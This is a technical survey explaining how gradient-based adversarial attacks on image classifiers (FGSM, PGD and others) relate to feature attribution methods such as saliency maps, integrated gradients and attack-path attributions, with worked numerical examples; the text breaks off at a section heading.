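# Adversarial attack paths and feature attribution

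## What adversarial attacks and feature attributions compute

An adversarial attack slightly changes an input to a machine-learning model so that the model gives a different and usually wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A feature attribution assigns each feature of an input, such as each pixel of an image, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. People run attacks to find out how easily a model fails, and they compute attributions to find out why it answered as it did. Many methods of both kinds use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input.

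The two literatures are also the same age. In December 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) plotted this gradient over the pixels of a photograph and called the result a saliency map. That same month, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs only one gradient. In March 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced an attribution method called integrated gradients (IG). In June, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard attack.

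### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and assigns it to one of several classes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has three colour values. From these a neural network computes one raw score z_c for each class c, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

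p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is near zero when the network puts almost all the probability on y and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the loss is small on the training data. Attacks and attributions hold the parameters fixed and vary x.

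The input gradient of a number F that the network computes is the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂x_i, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which F changes when feature i alone changes by a very small amount. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, calculates the whole list in one backward pass, so the gradient takes little compute even for an image with 150,528 features.

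The score function F can be a logit, a probability or the loss. The choice affects which logits contribute to the gradient. For the cross-entropy loss, ∇L = −∇p_y / p_y, so the direction that raises the loss fastest is also the one that lowers the probability of the correct class fastest. Written in logits, the same gradient is Σ_c p_c ∇z_c − ∇z_y, which depends on the logits of all the other classes too. A class can gain probability merely because the scores of other classes fall, so Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits. Sarpong and Commey (2026) also take the logit as the number to explain in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability.

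### Attacks

Mądry and colleagues write an attack as a maximisation problem. Given an input x with correct class y, find the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, normally every change whose size stays within a budget ε. Three measures of size are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For example, the change (0.3, 0, −0.4) has an L∞ norm of 0.4, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L1 norm of 0.7. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L1 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. *NERO-Net* (2026), a paper on designing robust networks, also lists the L0 "norm", which is the number of features changed.

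Budgets measured in different norms are hard to compare from their numbers alone. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) pairs an L∞ budget of 3/255, three brightness levels out of 255, with an L2 budget of 5. If all 150,528 input values change by the full 3/255, the L2 length of the change is about 4.6, so the two budgets are similar in size even though 5 is several hundred times 3/255.

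FGSM solves the maximisation approximately, by treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i. When no feature may move by more than ε, the sum is largest if each feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its own derivative:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ_i |g_i|. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this sum explains why adversarial examples exist. The size of the change, measured by L∞, stays at ε however many features there are, but its effect on a linear unit grows in proportion to their number, so in high dimensions many negligible changes add up to a large one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they changed the GoogLeNet network's prediction with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits with pixel values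 from 0 to 1, ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%. The linear approximation is exact for logistic regression, whose error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack.

For a deep network the approximation holds only close to x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM aims at speed and does not look for the smallest change that works. The same paper describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues, who took many small steps in place of one large one and recomputed the gradient each time. PGD has this form:

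x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇L(x^t, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. Under an L∞ budget, the projection clips every feature to within ε of its original value. Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker steps along the gradient divided by its length, then pulls any result outside the ball of radius ε around x back to the ball's surface. The sequence x^0, x^1, x^2, ... is the attack path. A later version, APGD, adjusts its step size during the attack. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes it as the parameter-free successor to PGD.

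An experiment by Mądry and colleagues helps show how useful an attack path is as evidence about a model. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and for each image the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which their tests on two small image collections support but cannot prove. The end points were far apart, with angles near 90 degrees between them. An attack's final loss is therefore nearly reproducible, but its end point, and so its path, depends on where it starts.

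All of this describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack pushes towards one chosen class t by lowering the loss for t. In the FGSM formula, y becomes t and the plus sign becomes a minus. Szegedy and colleagues also used a targeted attack, but they fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest Euclidean change that produced it, using an optimisation routine called L-BFGS. The network AlexNet classified their altered photographs as ostriches after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

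### Saliency maps and the flat-output problem

In a linear model, score = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b, each weight measures how strongly its feature affects the score. A deep network has no such weights, but near a given image it is approximately a linear model whose weights are the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues therefore took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel and displayed these values as an image.

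They also interpreted the map's bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, a description that could come from a paper on attacks. FGSM and the saliency map use the same kind of gradient, but FGSM keeps only the sign of each derivative, while the map keeps only its size.

As evidence that its maps locate something real, "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses them to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, with a network trained without any information on where objects were. A colour-segmentation step also helped locate the objects, so the result shows that gradients carry some information about location, but it shows little about how accurate each pixel's score is.

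There is no single correct set of attribution scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an attribution has as many unknowns as the input has features, but only one prediction to fit them to. Different methods therefore rely on different assumptions and produce different scores. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

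The saliency map has a more specific defect, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with a network of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the saliency map gives x a score of zero, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would make the output 0. This is called saturation. Real classifiers come close to it whenever they are confident, because the gradient of a softmax probability shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Saturation affects attacks less, because taking the gradient's sign or dividing by its length produces a full-sized step even when the gradient is tiny. But an attack starting from x = 2 in this example would never move, because the gradient there is exactly zero.

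### Integrated gradients

IG avoids the flat spot by looking at more than one point. It compares the input x with a reference input x′, the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative with respect to feature i along this line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature. In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average derivative is therefore 1/2 and the change is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the difference in output between the baseline and the input. The scores of all the features always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

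In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. A coarse sum can be wrong even in the toy case. Ten points on the line from 0 to 2 include x = 1, where the slope jumps, so the score is 0.8 or 1.0 depending on which slope the software uses there.

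### The baseline problem

Sundararajan and colleagues justify comparing an input with a baseline by appealing to the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they imagine the outcome without it, and the baseline represents that absence. For images, they recommend a black picture, on which an object classifier gives a score near zero.

With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the input gets a score of zero, whatever its gradient, because x_i − x′_i is zero. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose body can receive no credit for the answer "camera". This fault is more serious in medicine. Black is a common baseline for retinal scans, but *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects it for photographs of skin, because dark colour is a strong sign of melanoma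 and a black baseline would give the lesion almost no importance.

Choosing another baseline colour only changes which colour is ignored, because any constant baseline makes its own value unimportant by definition, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) observes. That paper proposes expected gradients, which averages over many baselines drawn from a dataset. Black pixels then no longer automatically receive zero attribution, but the user has to choose the dataset. A random noise baseline also avoids ignoring a particular colour, but *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that noise and black images are both unlike anything the network has seen in training, so the explanation is relative to an implausible input.

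The choice of baseline can nearly double the measured quality of Integrated Gradients (IG) attributions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet pictures using DiffID, a quality measure on which higher is better. On the same network, IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture.

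*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) presents having to choose a baseline as an advantage, because an explicit baseline specifies which question the attribution answers. This holds when the user has a definite comparison in mind, such as this patient against a healthy one. For an ordinary photograph, there is no agreement on what a "missing" pixel looks like, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats each usual baseline as a separate assumption about it. The choice is still an open problem, and *FRInGe* (2026) lists it as a recurring practical difficulty and warns that different baselines can lead to qualitatively different explanations.

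Once an attack is fixed, the model and the input determine the adversarial example, so it can serve as a baseline that nobody has to pick by eye. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) proposed using it this way and summing gradients along the attack's own path. Sundararajan and colleagues had advised against adversarial baselines in 2017 because traces of the artificial change could end up in the scores. The proposal is appealing in practice because an iterative attack already computes a gradient at every step. But the attack uses those gradients to set its next step, while integrated gradients collects them along a line fixed in advance. This raises the question of whether an attack's path can also supply attribution scores.

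## Turning an attack path into attribution scores

For any path between two inputs, a feature's attribution score is the sum, over small steps along the path, of the feature's derivative times the distance the feature moved. If the path is an attack path, the result is an attack-path attribution, and its baseline is the input where the attack ends. The attribution scores depend strongly on how the attack measures the size of a change, even when the attack takes a single step and the model's score is linear.

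### One step on a linear score

The made-up score F(x) = 3x_1 − x_2 + 0.5x_3 has three features, and its gradient is w = (3, −1, 0.5) at every input. An attacker wants to lower F as far as possible with a change δ of size ε. This changes F by 3δ_1 − δ_2 + 0.5δ_3, and the best δ depends on the norm used to measure its size.

Under an L∞ budget, the best change is the FGSM step, taken here in the direction that lowers F, which moves all three features by the full ε. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps against the gradient, δ = −εw/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ ≈ 3.2 is the gradient's Euclidean length. The change to feature i then lowers F by εw_i²/‖w‖. Under an L1 budget, the attacker moves only x_1, by the full ε, because each unit of movement has the largest effect there.

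| Budget | Best change δ | Fall in F | Share of x_1 | Share of x_2 | Share of x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−ε, +ε, −ε) | 4.5ε | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| L2 | (−0.94ε, +0.31ε, −0.16ε) | 3.2ε | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| L1 | (−ε, 0, 0) | 3ε | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The L∞ shares are proportional to |w_i| and the L2 shares to w_i². More generally, for an Lp budget with p above 1, the shares are proportional to |w_i|^q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the share of the feature with the largest |w_i| approaches 1.

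All three attacks give x_1 the highest score, but they give the other features different shares. On an image these differences can be very large. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which presents an attack-path method, compares a pixel whose derivative is 0.01 with one whose derivative is 0.71. A sign step moves both pixels equally far, so the second pixel's share is 71 times the first's. A step along the normalised gradient moves each pixel in proportion to its derivative, so the second pixel's share is about 5,000 times the first's.

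On the same linear score, IG attributes w_i(x_i − x′_i) to feature i, so its attributions depend on the input. For the input (1, 4, 2) and an all-zero baseline, they are 3, −4 and 1. The L∞ attack instead gives 3ε, ε and 0.5ε at every input. If the attacker stops at the decision boundary, the distance travelled depends on the input, but each feature's share of the total still depends only on the model. In a deep network, the gradient varies from input to input, so the shares do too.

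The shares also depend on the units of the features. Recording x_3 in a unit ten times as large makes its values ten times smaller and raises its weight to 5, which changes the L∞ shares to 33%, 11% and 56%. IG's scores stay the same, because the larger weight multiplies a smaller change. Pixels share one brightness scale, so the problem hardly arises for images. For a table of ages, incomes and blood pressures, the user has to decide which changes count as equally large before running the attack.

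### The path identity

When the score function is curved, its gradient changes along the way, and the products have to be added up over many small steps. Let γ(t) be a smooth path that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1. By the chain rule, the score function F changes along the path at the rate

dF(γ(t))/dt = Σ_i ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i · γ_i′(t)

where γ_i′(t) is the speed at which feature i moves. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

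F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)) = Σ_i ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i · γ_i′(t) dt

The left side is the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Each integral on the right is the score of one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution method for each path this way and note that all of them satisfy completeness. On a straight line, γ_i′(t) is the constant x_i − x′_i, which moves outside the integral and leaves the formula for IG.

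This derivation isn't specific to inputs or attacks. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same identity to training. The path runs through the network's parameters, from the first training step to the last, and the scores divide the fall in training loss among the parameters.

The chain rule requires a gradient, and networks built from ReLUs have kinks where no gradient exists. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this condition is too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They proved that the identity holds if F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its slope never exceeds some fixed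 limit, and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. Common networks are Lipschitz continuous, but they can fail the second condition because max(x_1, x_2) has no gradient anywhere on the line x_1 = x_2, and a path can run along that line.

*Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) covers this case too. It proves that for a continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces, the chain rule holds at almost every point of any Lipschitz path, even along a kink, using the gradient of any piece that meets at that point. The proof uses a generalised notion of gradient from *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019), which analyses what automatic differentiation computes for functions with kinks.

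This protects the total but not the individual scores. For example, max(x_1, x_2) rises from 0 to 1 along the line x_1 = x_2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the software uses the gradient (1, 0) at ties, x_1 gets a score of 1 and x_2 gets 0. If it uses (0, 1), the scores swap. An attack that lowers max(x_1, x_2) soon reaches this line because it keeps moving whichever feature is larger, and it then zigzags across the line.

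### What a successful attack maximises

Now let F be the loss and follow the path from the original input x to the attacked input x + δ. Write A_i for the loss attribution of feature i along that path. The identity becomes

L(x + δ, y) = L(x, y) + Σ_i A_i

The attacker cannot alter L(x, y), so the δ that maximises the loss also maximises the sum of the loss attributions.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proved this equality while looking for a way to train networks whose explanations stay stable. They added a penalty to the training loss equal to the size of the largest loss attribution that an attacker could cause within the budget. If "size" is the plain sum of the scores, the penalised loss is exactly the loss under attack, which Chen and colleagues identify as the robust training objective of Mądry and colleagues. This result gives only limited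 support for treating attack and attribution as one procedure, because the equality holds for every curve between the two inputs and so gives no reason to prefer the attack's own path. A straight line to the same adversarial example yields the same maximal sum. Chen and colleagues also point out that the sum is a weak measure, since large scores of opposite sign can cancel.

They therefore tried the sum of absolute values, which prevents scores from cancelling. For a one-layer model with an L∞ budget, the two penalties are identical. Both lower the model's margin, its score in favour of the correct class, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with weights 3, −1 and 0.5, that is the 4.5ε computed above. The penalties agree because the best attack on a linear score moves every feature in the direction that lowers the margin, so no scores cancel. In a deep network, the absolute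 values can add up to more than the plain sum.

### Three attacks on a product of two features

A second made-up example shows the effect of curvature. Let f(x_1, x_2) = x_1·x_2, and let the model predict class A whenever f is positive. The input is (2, 1), where f = 2. The attacker lowers f in very small steps until f reaches zero, the decision boundary. The gradient is (x_2, x_1), so each feature's derivative is the value of the other feature.

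With an L∞ measure, both features fall at the same speed, and the attack runs straight from (2, 1) to (1, 0). Reversed, the path is (1 + s, s) for s from 0 to 1. The scores are ∫₀¹ s ds = 0.5 for x_1 and ∫₀¹ (1 + s) ds = 1.5 for x_2.

With an L2 measure, the attack follows the gradient, so x_1 falls at a rate proportional to x_2, and x_2 at a rate proportional to x_1. Since x_1² − x_2² stays at its initial value of 3, the path is a curve that meets the boundary at (√3, 0), or about (1.73, 0). The score of x_1 is 1 − ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.18, which leaves 1.82 for x_2.

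With an L1 measure, only the feature with the larger derivative moves. Here that feature is x_2, because its derivative stays at 2 while the derivative of x_1 falls from 1 to 0. The attack ends at (2, 0), and x_2 gets the whole score.

| Path | Baseline | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| L2 attack | (1.73, 0) | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| L1 attack | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
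| Straight line from zero (IG) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Every row sums to 2, as completeness requires, but the share of x_1 ranges from zero to half. Lerma and Lucas use the same function to interpret the scores geometrically. The score of x_1 is the area between the path and the horizontal axis, and the score of x_2 is the area between the path and the vertical axis. The two areas fill the 2-by-1 rectangle below and to the left of the input, so bending the path moves area from one feature to the other without changing the total.

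The rows differ in baseline and route, and the baseline has the larger effect here. A straight line from (1.73, 0) to (2, 1) would give x_1 a score of 0.13, compared with 0.18 along the curve. The L∞ and L1 attacks both follow straight lines, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from the baseline.

The 0.5 that the L∞ attack gives to x_1 is somewhat suspect. The attack needs a budget of 1 to bring x_2 to zero, and with that budget it could reach the boundary at (2, 0) by moving x_2 alone. It also moves x_1 because moving more features doesn't use up more of an L∞ budget. The score correctly describes the path taken, but it would mislead a user who wants to know which changes were necessary.

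### Finite steps and the direction of the path

Real attacks take few steps. Zhu and colleagues report that theirs usually needs between 3 and 10, far fewer than the points that IG needs. With so few steps, it matters which gradient goes with each movement. Suppose the L∞ attack on the product takes two steps of 0.5:

| Step | Movement | Gradient at the start | Gradient at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
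| (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |

Multiplying each movement by the gradient at its start gives −0.75 for x_1 and −1.75 for x_2, a total of −2.5, although f fell by only 2. Multiplying by the average of the two end gradients gives −0.5 and −1.5, which correctly add up to −2. The average is exact here because the gradient of a product of two features changes linearly along a straight step.

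These numbers are negative because they were computed along the attack, which moves away from the input. An attribution compares the input with the baseline, so the path has to run from the baseline, here the adversarial example, back to the input. Reversing the path leaves every gradient unchanged but flips the sign of every movement, and therefore of every score. The scores become 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to f(input) − f(baseline) = 2.

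Published methods handle the reversal differently. Pan and colleagues subtract each product as their attack proceeds, while Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, number the points of their path backwards. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss, which rises as the attack proceeds, so they keep the attack's direction and don't need to change the sign. A missing minus sign inverts the whole map, so the features that most supported the prediction appear to oppose it most.

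For the product example, using only the start gradients over n equal steps gives a total of 2 + 1/n. Ten steps give 2.1 and a hundred give 2.01, and doubling the number of steps halves the error. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) writes the effect of a single training update as the gradient at the start times the step, plus a remainder due to curvature. The error here comes from leaving out the same kind of remainder, which for the product is δ_1·δ_2 in each step. This remainder arises only because both features move together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step gives half of it to each feature, as a straight path within the step does.

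The averaging needs almost no extra compute, because the end of one step is the start of the next. Zhu and colleagues derive the same rule from a second-order Taylor expansion by replacing the second derivatives with the difference between neighbouring gradients. Lan and colleagues added the gradient at the midpoint and weighted the three gradients 1, 4 and 1. This doubled the computation and, by their account, reduced the accumulated error from first to fourth order. They also halved the step size until the error in each training step's loss change was below 0.001.

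Averaging the start and end gradients can still fail in a ReLU network. Each logit is linear within a region where no ReLU switches on or off, so the start gradient alone gives the exact change for a step inside one region. Errors come from steps that cross into another region. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from 2 to 0.5 lowers f by 0.5. The start gradient is 0 and predicts no change, while the averaged gradient predicts a fall of 0.75. Shorter steps reduce the error, and comparing the total of the scores with the actual change in output detects it with very little extra computation. But a correct total does not guarantee correct scores, because an error in one feature can cancel an error in another.

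### Why steepest descent gives every feature the same sign

In the linear example, x_2 has a weight of −1, so a positive value of x_2 counts against the class. IG gives x_2 a negative score when the baseline is zero, but the L∞ and L2 attacks give it a positive score, and the L1 attack gives it zero.

The reason is general. Suppose the attack takes the steepest downhill step on the very score F being explained, and let g be the gradient of F. Under any of the three norms, the step moves each feature against its own derivative or leaves it where it is:

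δ_i = −a_i · sign(g_i), with a_i ≥ 0

The product for feature i is then g_i·δ_i = −a_i·|g_i|. Reversing the path changes this to a_i·|g_i|, which is never negative. This holds at every step, so each feature's sum is also never negative.

Such a map cannot show evidence against the class. A high score means that the attacker could lower F by moving the feature, whether the feature's present value supports the class or opposes it. In the linear example, the attack lowers F by raising x_2. If x_2 records a symptom that makes a disease less likely, a doctor could misread its positive score as support for the diagnosis. The direction in which the attacker moved the feature distinguishes the two cases, but a map of the products alone discards it.

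The result holds when steps are very small or when the gradient is taken at the start of each step, but practical attacks can break it. Lan and colleagues list three reasons why a parameter may move the wrong way during training: a noisy gradient, momentum from earlier steps, and a step so long that it overshoots. These effects are strong in training. In one of their networks, a ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, only 50.7% of the parameters helped to lower the loss in an average step. An attack on one fixed input usually has the exact gradient, so only momentum and overshooting remain. Projection back into a Euclidean budget can also move a feature against the direction of the step, because it shrinks all the accumulated changes at once. Clipping to an L∞ budget cannot reverse a feature's movement in this way because it only shortens it.

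A more deliberate exception is to attack one class's output and explain another's. Pan and colleagues raise the probability of a wrong class but attribute the probability of the correct class. Feature j then scores positively only where the two derivatives have opposite signs, and it can score negatively elsewhere. With only two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites and every score is again non-negative.

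Explaining a logit while attacking the loss can produce scores with a negative total even when the attack succeeds. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which an attack changes the outputs of three classes from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction moves from the third class to the second, but the third class's output rises. If these numbers are logits, the scores for the third class sum to −0.05, as if the features had on balance counted against the original prediction. The softmax probability of the third class falls from 35.6% to 33.8%, so explaining the probability instead gives a positive total for the same attack path.

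### Splitting each output change by gradient size

Several attribution methods produce same-sign scores without running an attack. They take any path, measure how much the output changes in each step, and divide that change among the features according to the size of their derivatives. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, write all such methods in one form:

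score of feature i = Σ_k w_i(g^k) · Δf^k

Here Δf^k is the output change in step k, g^k is the gradient at that step, and the weights w_i are non-negative and sum to 1. Every feature's contribution in a step has the sign of Δf^k. If the output rises at every step, as it does along a reversed steepest-descent path, no feature can receive a negative score.

*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) uses the weights g_i²/Σ_j g_j². It splits each step of a path into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, the output does not change along the perpendicular part, so IDGI drops that part's contributions as noise. The remaining part is the Euclidean steepest step that would produce the same change in output, so IDGI in effect replaces every step of the path with a small L2 attack. It changes nothing on a path that already follows the gradient in very small steps.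 On the L∞ path of the product example, it lowers the score of x_1 from 0.5 to 0.23 and raises that of x_2 to 1.77.

The term "noise" is open to dispute, because the contributions that IDGI drops sum to zero overall but need not be zero for each feature. In the earlier linear example, with input (1, 0, 0) and an all-zero baseline, only x_1 differs from the baseline, and IG gives it the full score of 3. IDGI gives x_1 2.63 and divides the other 0.37 between x_2 and x_3, which did not change. With input (1, 1, 1), IG gives 3, −1 and 0.5, while IDGI gives 2.20, 0.24 and 0.06, which removes the only evidence against the class, the negative score for x_2.

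*Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) repeated the IDGI tests on ten image classifiers and mostly confirmed the reported improvement over the underlying methods. It also found that IDGI is more sensitive to the number of steps than those methods are. IDGI's derivation assumes that the output changes linearly along the gradient within each step, which holds only when the steps are short. In the product example, IDGI with the two-step L∞ path gives x_1 a score of 0.125, about half of the 0.23 it approaches with many steps. The total is still exactly 2, because IDGI measures each output change directly and then divides it among the features. Comparing totals therefore cannot reveal this error, as it can in an ordinary path attribution.

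Myana and colleagues replace the squared gradients with a softmax over them:

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

They derive this formula by finding the most even weights, those with the highest entropy, that keep the average squared derivative above a chosen threshold. The temperature τ sets how even the weights are. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the feature with the largest derivative, as in the L1 attack. As τ grows, the weights approach equality. For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and their preferred τ of 3, the weights are 89%, 6% and 5%.

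The formula has two side effects. It gives some score even to a pixel that doesn't influence the output, because the pixel's derivative is zero and exp(0) = 1. The shares also depend on the scale of the output. If F is divided by ten, the shares in the example become 34%, 33% and 33%, while the IDGI shares stay the same. A temperature that suits logits may therefore flatten a map computed from probabilities.

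In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, the entropy-regularised scores were on average about 55 times as stable under small input changes as those of the next-best method. Part of this gain is expected, because more even weights vary less when the gradient changes. On three tests of how well the scores rank pixels, the average lead was only 0.44%. At any single point on the path, |g_i|, g_i² and the softmax weights all put the features in the same order, so the schemes can rank pixels differently only because of how the scores add up over the path. IDGI did well on ranking but badly on location. On ResNet101, it scored 0.49 against 0.40 for IG in a test that revealed the top-ranked pixels first and tracked the model's confidence, but its overlap with the outline of the object was 0.02, against 0.08 for IG.

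Myana and colleagues also tested the effect of restoring the lost signs. They multiplied each weight by the sign of its derivative, so that a feature's contributions cancel when its derivative keeps changing sign along the path. Overlap with the object rose on all six networks, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, but the share of correctly labelled pixels, the ranking scores and the stability all fell. Their explanation is that derivatives on the object mostly keep one sign along the path, while those in the background fluctuate. These tests used straight paths from a black image. An attack path might behave differently, because each movement in an attack matches the sign of the current derivative, which removes the cancellation that helped to locate the object.

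## Choosing the attack that draws the path

An attack-path attribution inherits every setting of its attack, and the published methods set up their attacks quite differently. Pan and colleagues introduced adversarial gradient integration (AGI). Zhiyu Zhu and colleagues followed with MFABA, and Zhuo and Ge with IG². *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as MFABA, uses attacks designed to fool several models at once.

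| Method | What the attack does | What the scores divide up | Step | End of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Raises the probability of one wrong class | Probability of the original class | Sign of the gradient, size 0.05 | The chosen class wins, or 20 steps |
| MFABA | Raises the loss | Loss, or probability of the original class | Sign or normalised gradient, size 0.01 | The label changes, or 50 steps |
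| IG² | Moves the last hidden layer towards that of a reference example | Output for the original class | Normalised gradient, size 1024 on ImageNet | 500 steps on ImageNet |
| AttEXplore | Raises the loss on 20 altered copies | Loss on those copies | Sign of the average gradient | 10 steps |

The step sizes in the table are not comparable. AGI's 0.05 is the change in every pixel value, while IG²'s 1024 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If an IG² step changed all 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 photograph equally, each would change by about two brightness levels.

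### AGI: one climb for each wrong class

To explain why a network assigns a photograph to class t, AGI runs as follows:

1. Draw 20 wrong classes at random.
2. For one of them, class i, compute the gradients of p_i and p_t at the current image.
3. Set the step d to 0.05 times the sign of the gradient of p_i.
4. Multiply d by the gradient of p_t, feature by feature, and subtract the result from the scores.
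5. Add d to the image. Repeat from step 2 until the network predicts class i or the attack has taken 20 steps.
6. Go back to the original photograph, take the next class, and finally add up all 20 sets of scores.

Pan and colleagues attack many classes separately and add the results. They chose this over simply lowering p_t, which gives the attacker no control over which wrong class rises. They argue that the descent would ideally end at an input where all classes are equally likely, but in practice it usually drifts into one class.

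To justify the addition, they start from the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of p_t is minus the sum of the gradients of all the wrong classes. From this they assume that AGI's scores, summed over all wrong classes, are equivalent to an IG explanation. They offer no proof, and the assumption fails a simple check. Suppose each attack takes one step of size η along the plain gradient of its class. Summed over all the wrong classes, the score of feature j is

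−η · ∂p_t/∂x_j · Σ_{i≠t} ∂p_i/∂x_j = η · (∂p_t/∂x_j)²

This is the squared derivative, which is never negative, whereas IG scores can have either sign. The attacks also reach different inputs after the first step, so the identity, which relates gradients at a single input, no longer connects them. AGI's sign steps break the identity even at the start, because a class with a probability of 0.0001 gets the same step size as one with a probability of 0.1.

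The totals don't match either. Each class's scores add up to roughly the fall in p_t along its path, so AGI's total over 20 classes can approach 20, while IG's total for a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing by 20 would correct the scale and make AGI an average over 20 adversarial baselines. The published relation also has a minus sign in front of IG, which cannot be right for the totals because both are positive whenever the original class is less probable at the baseline.

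### Is AGI's path straight in the last hidden layer?

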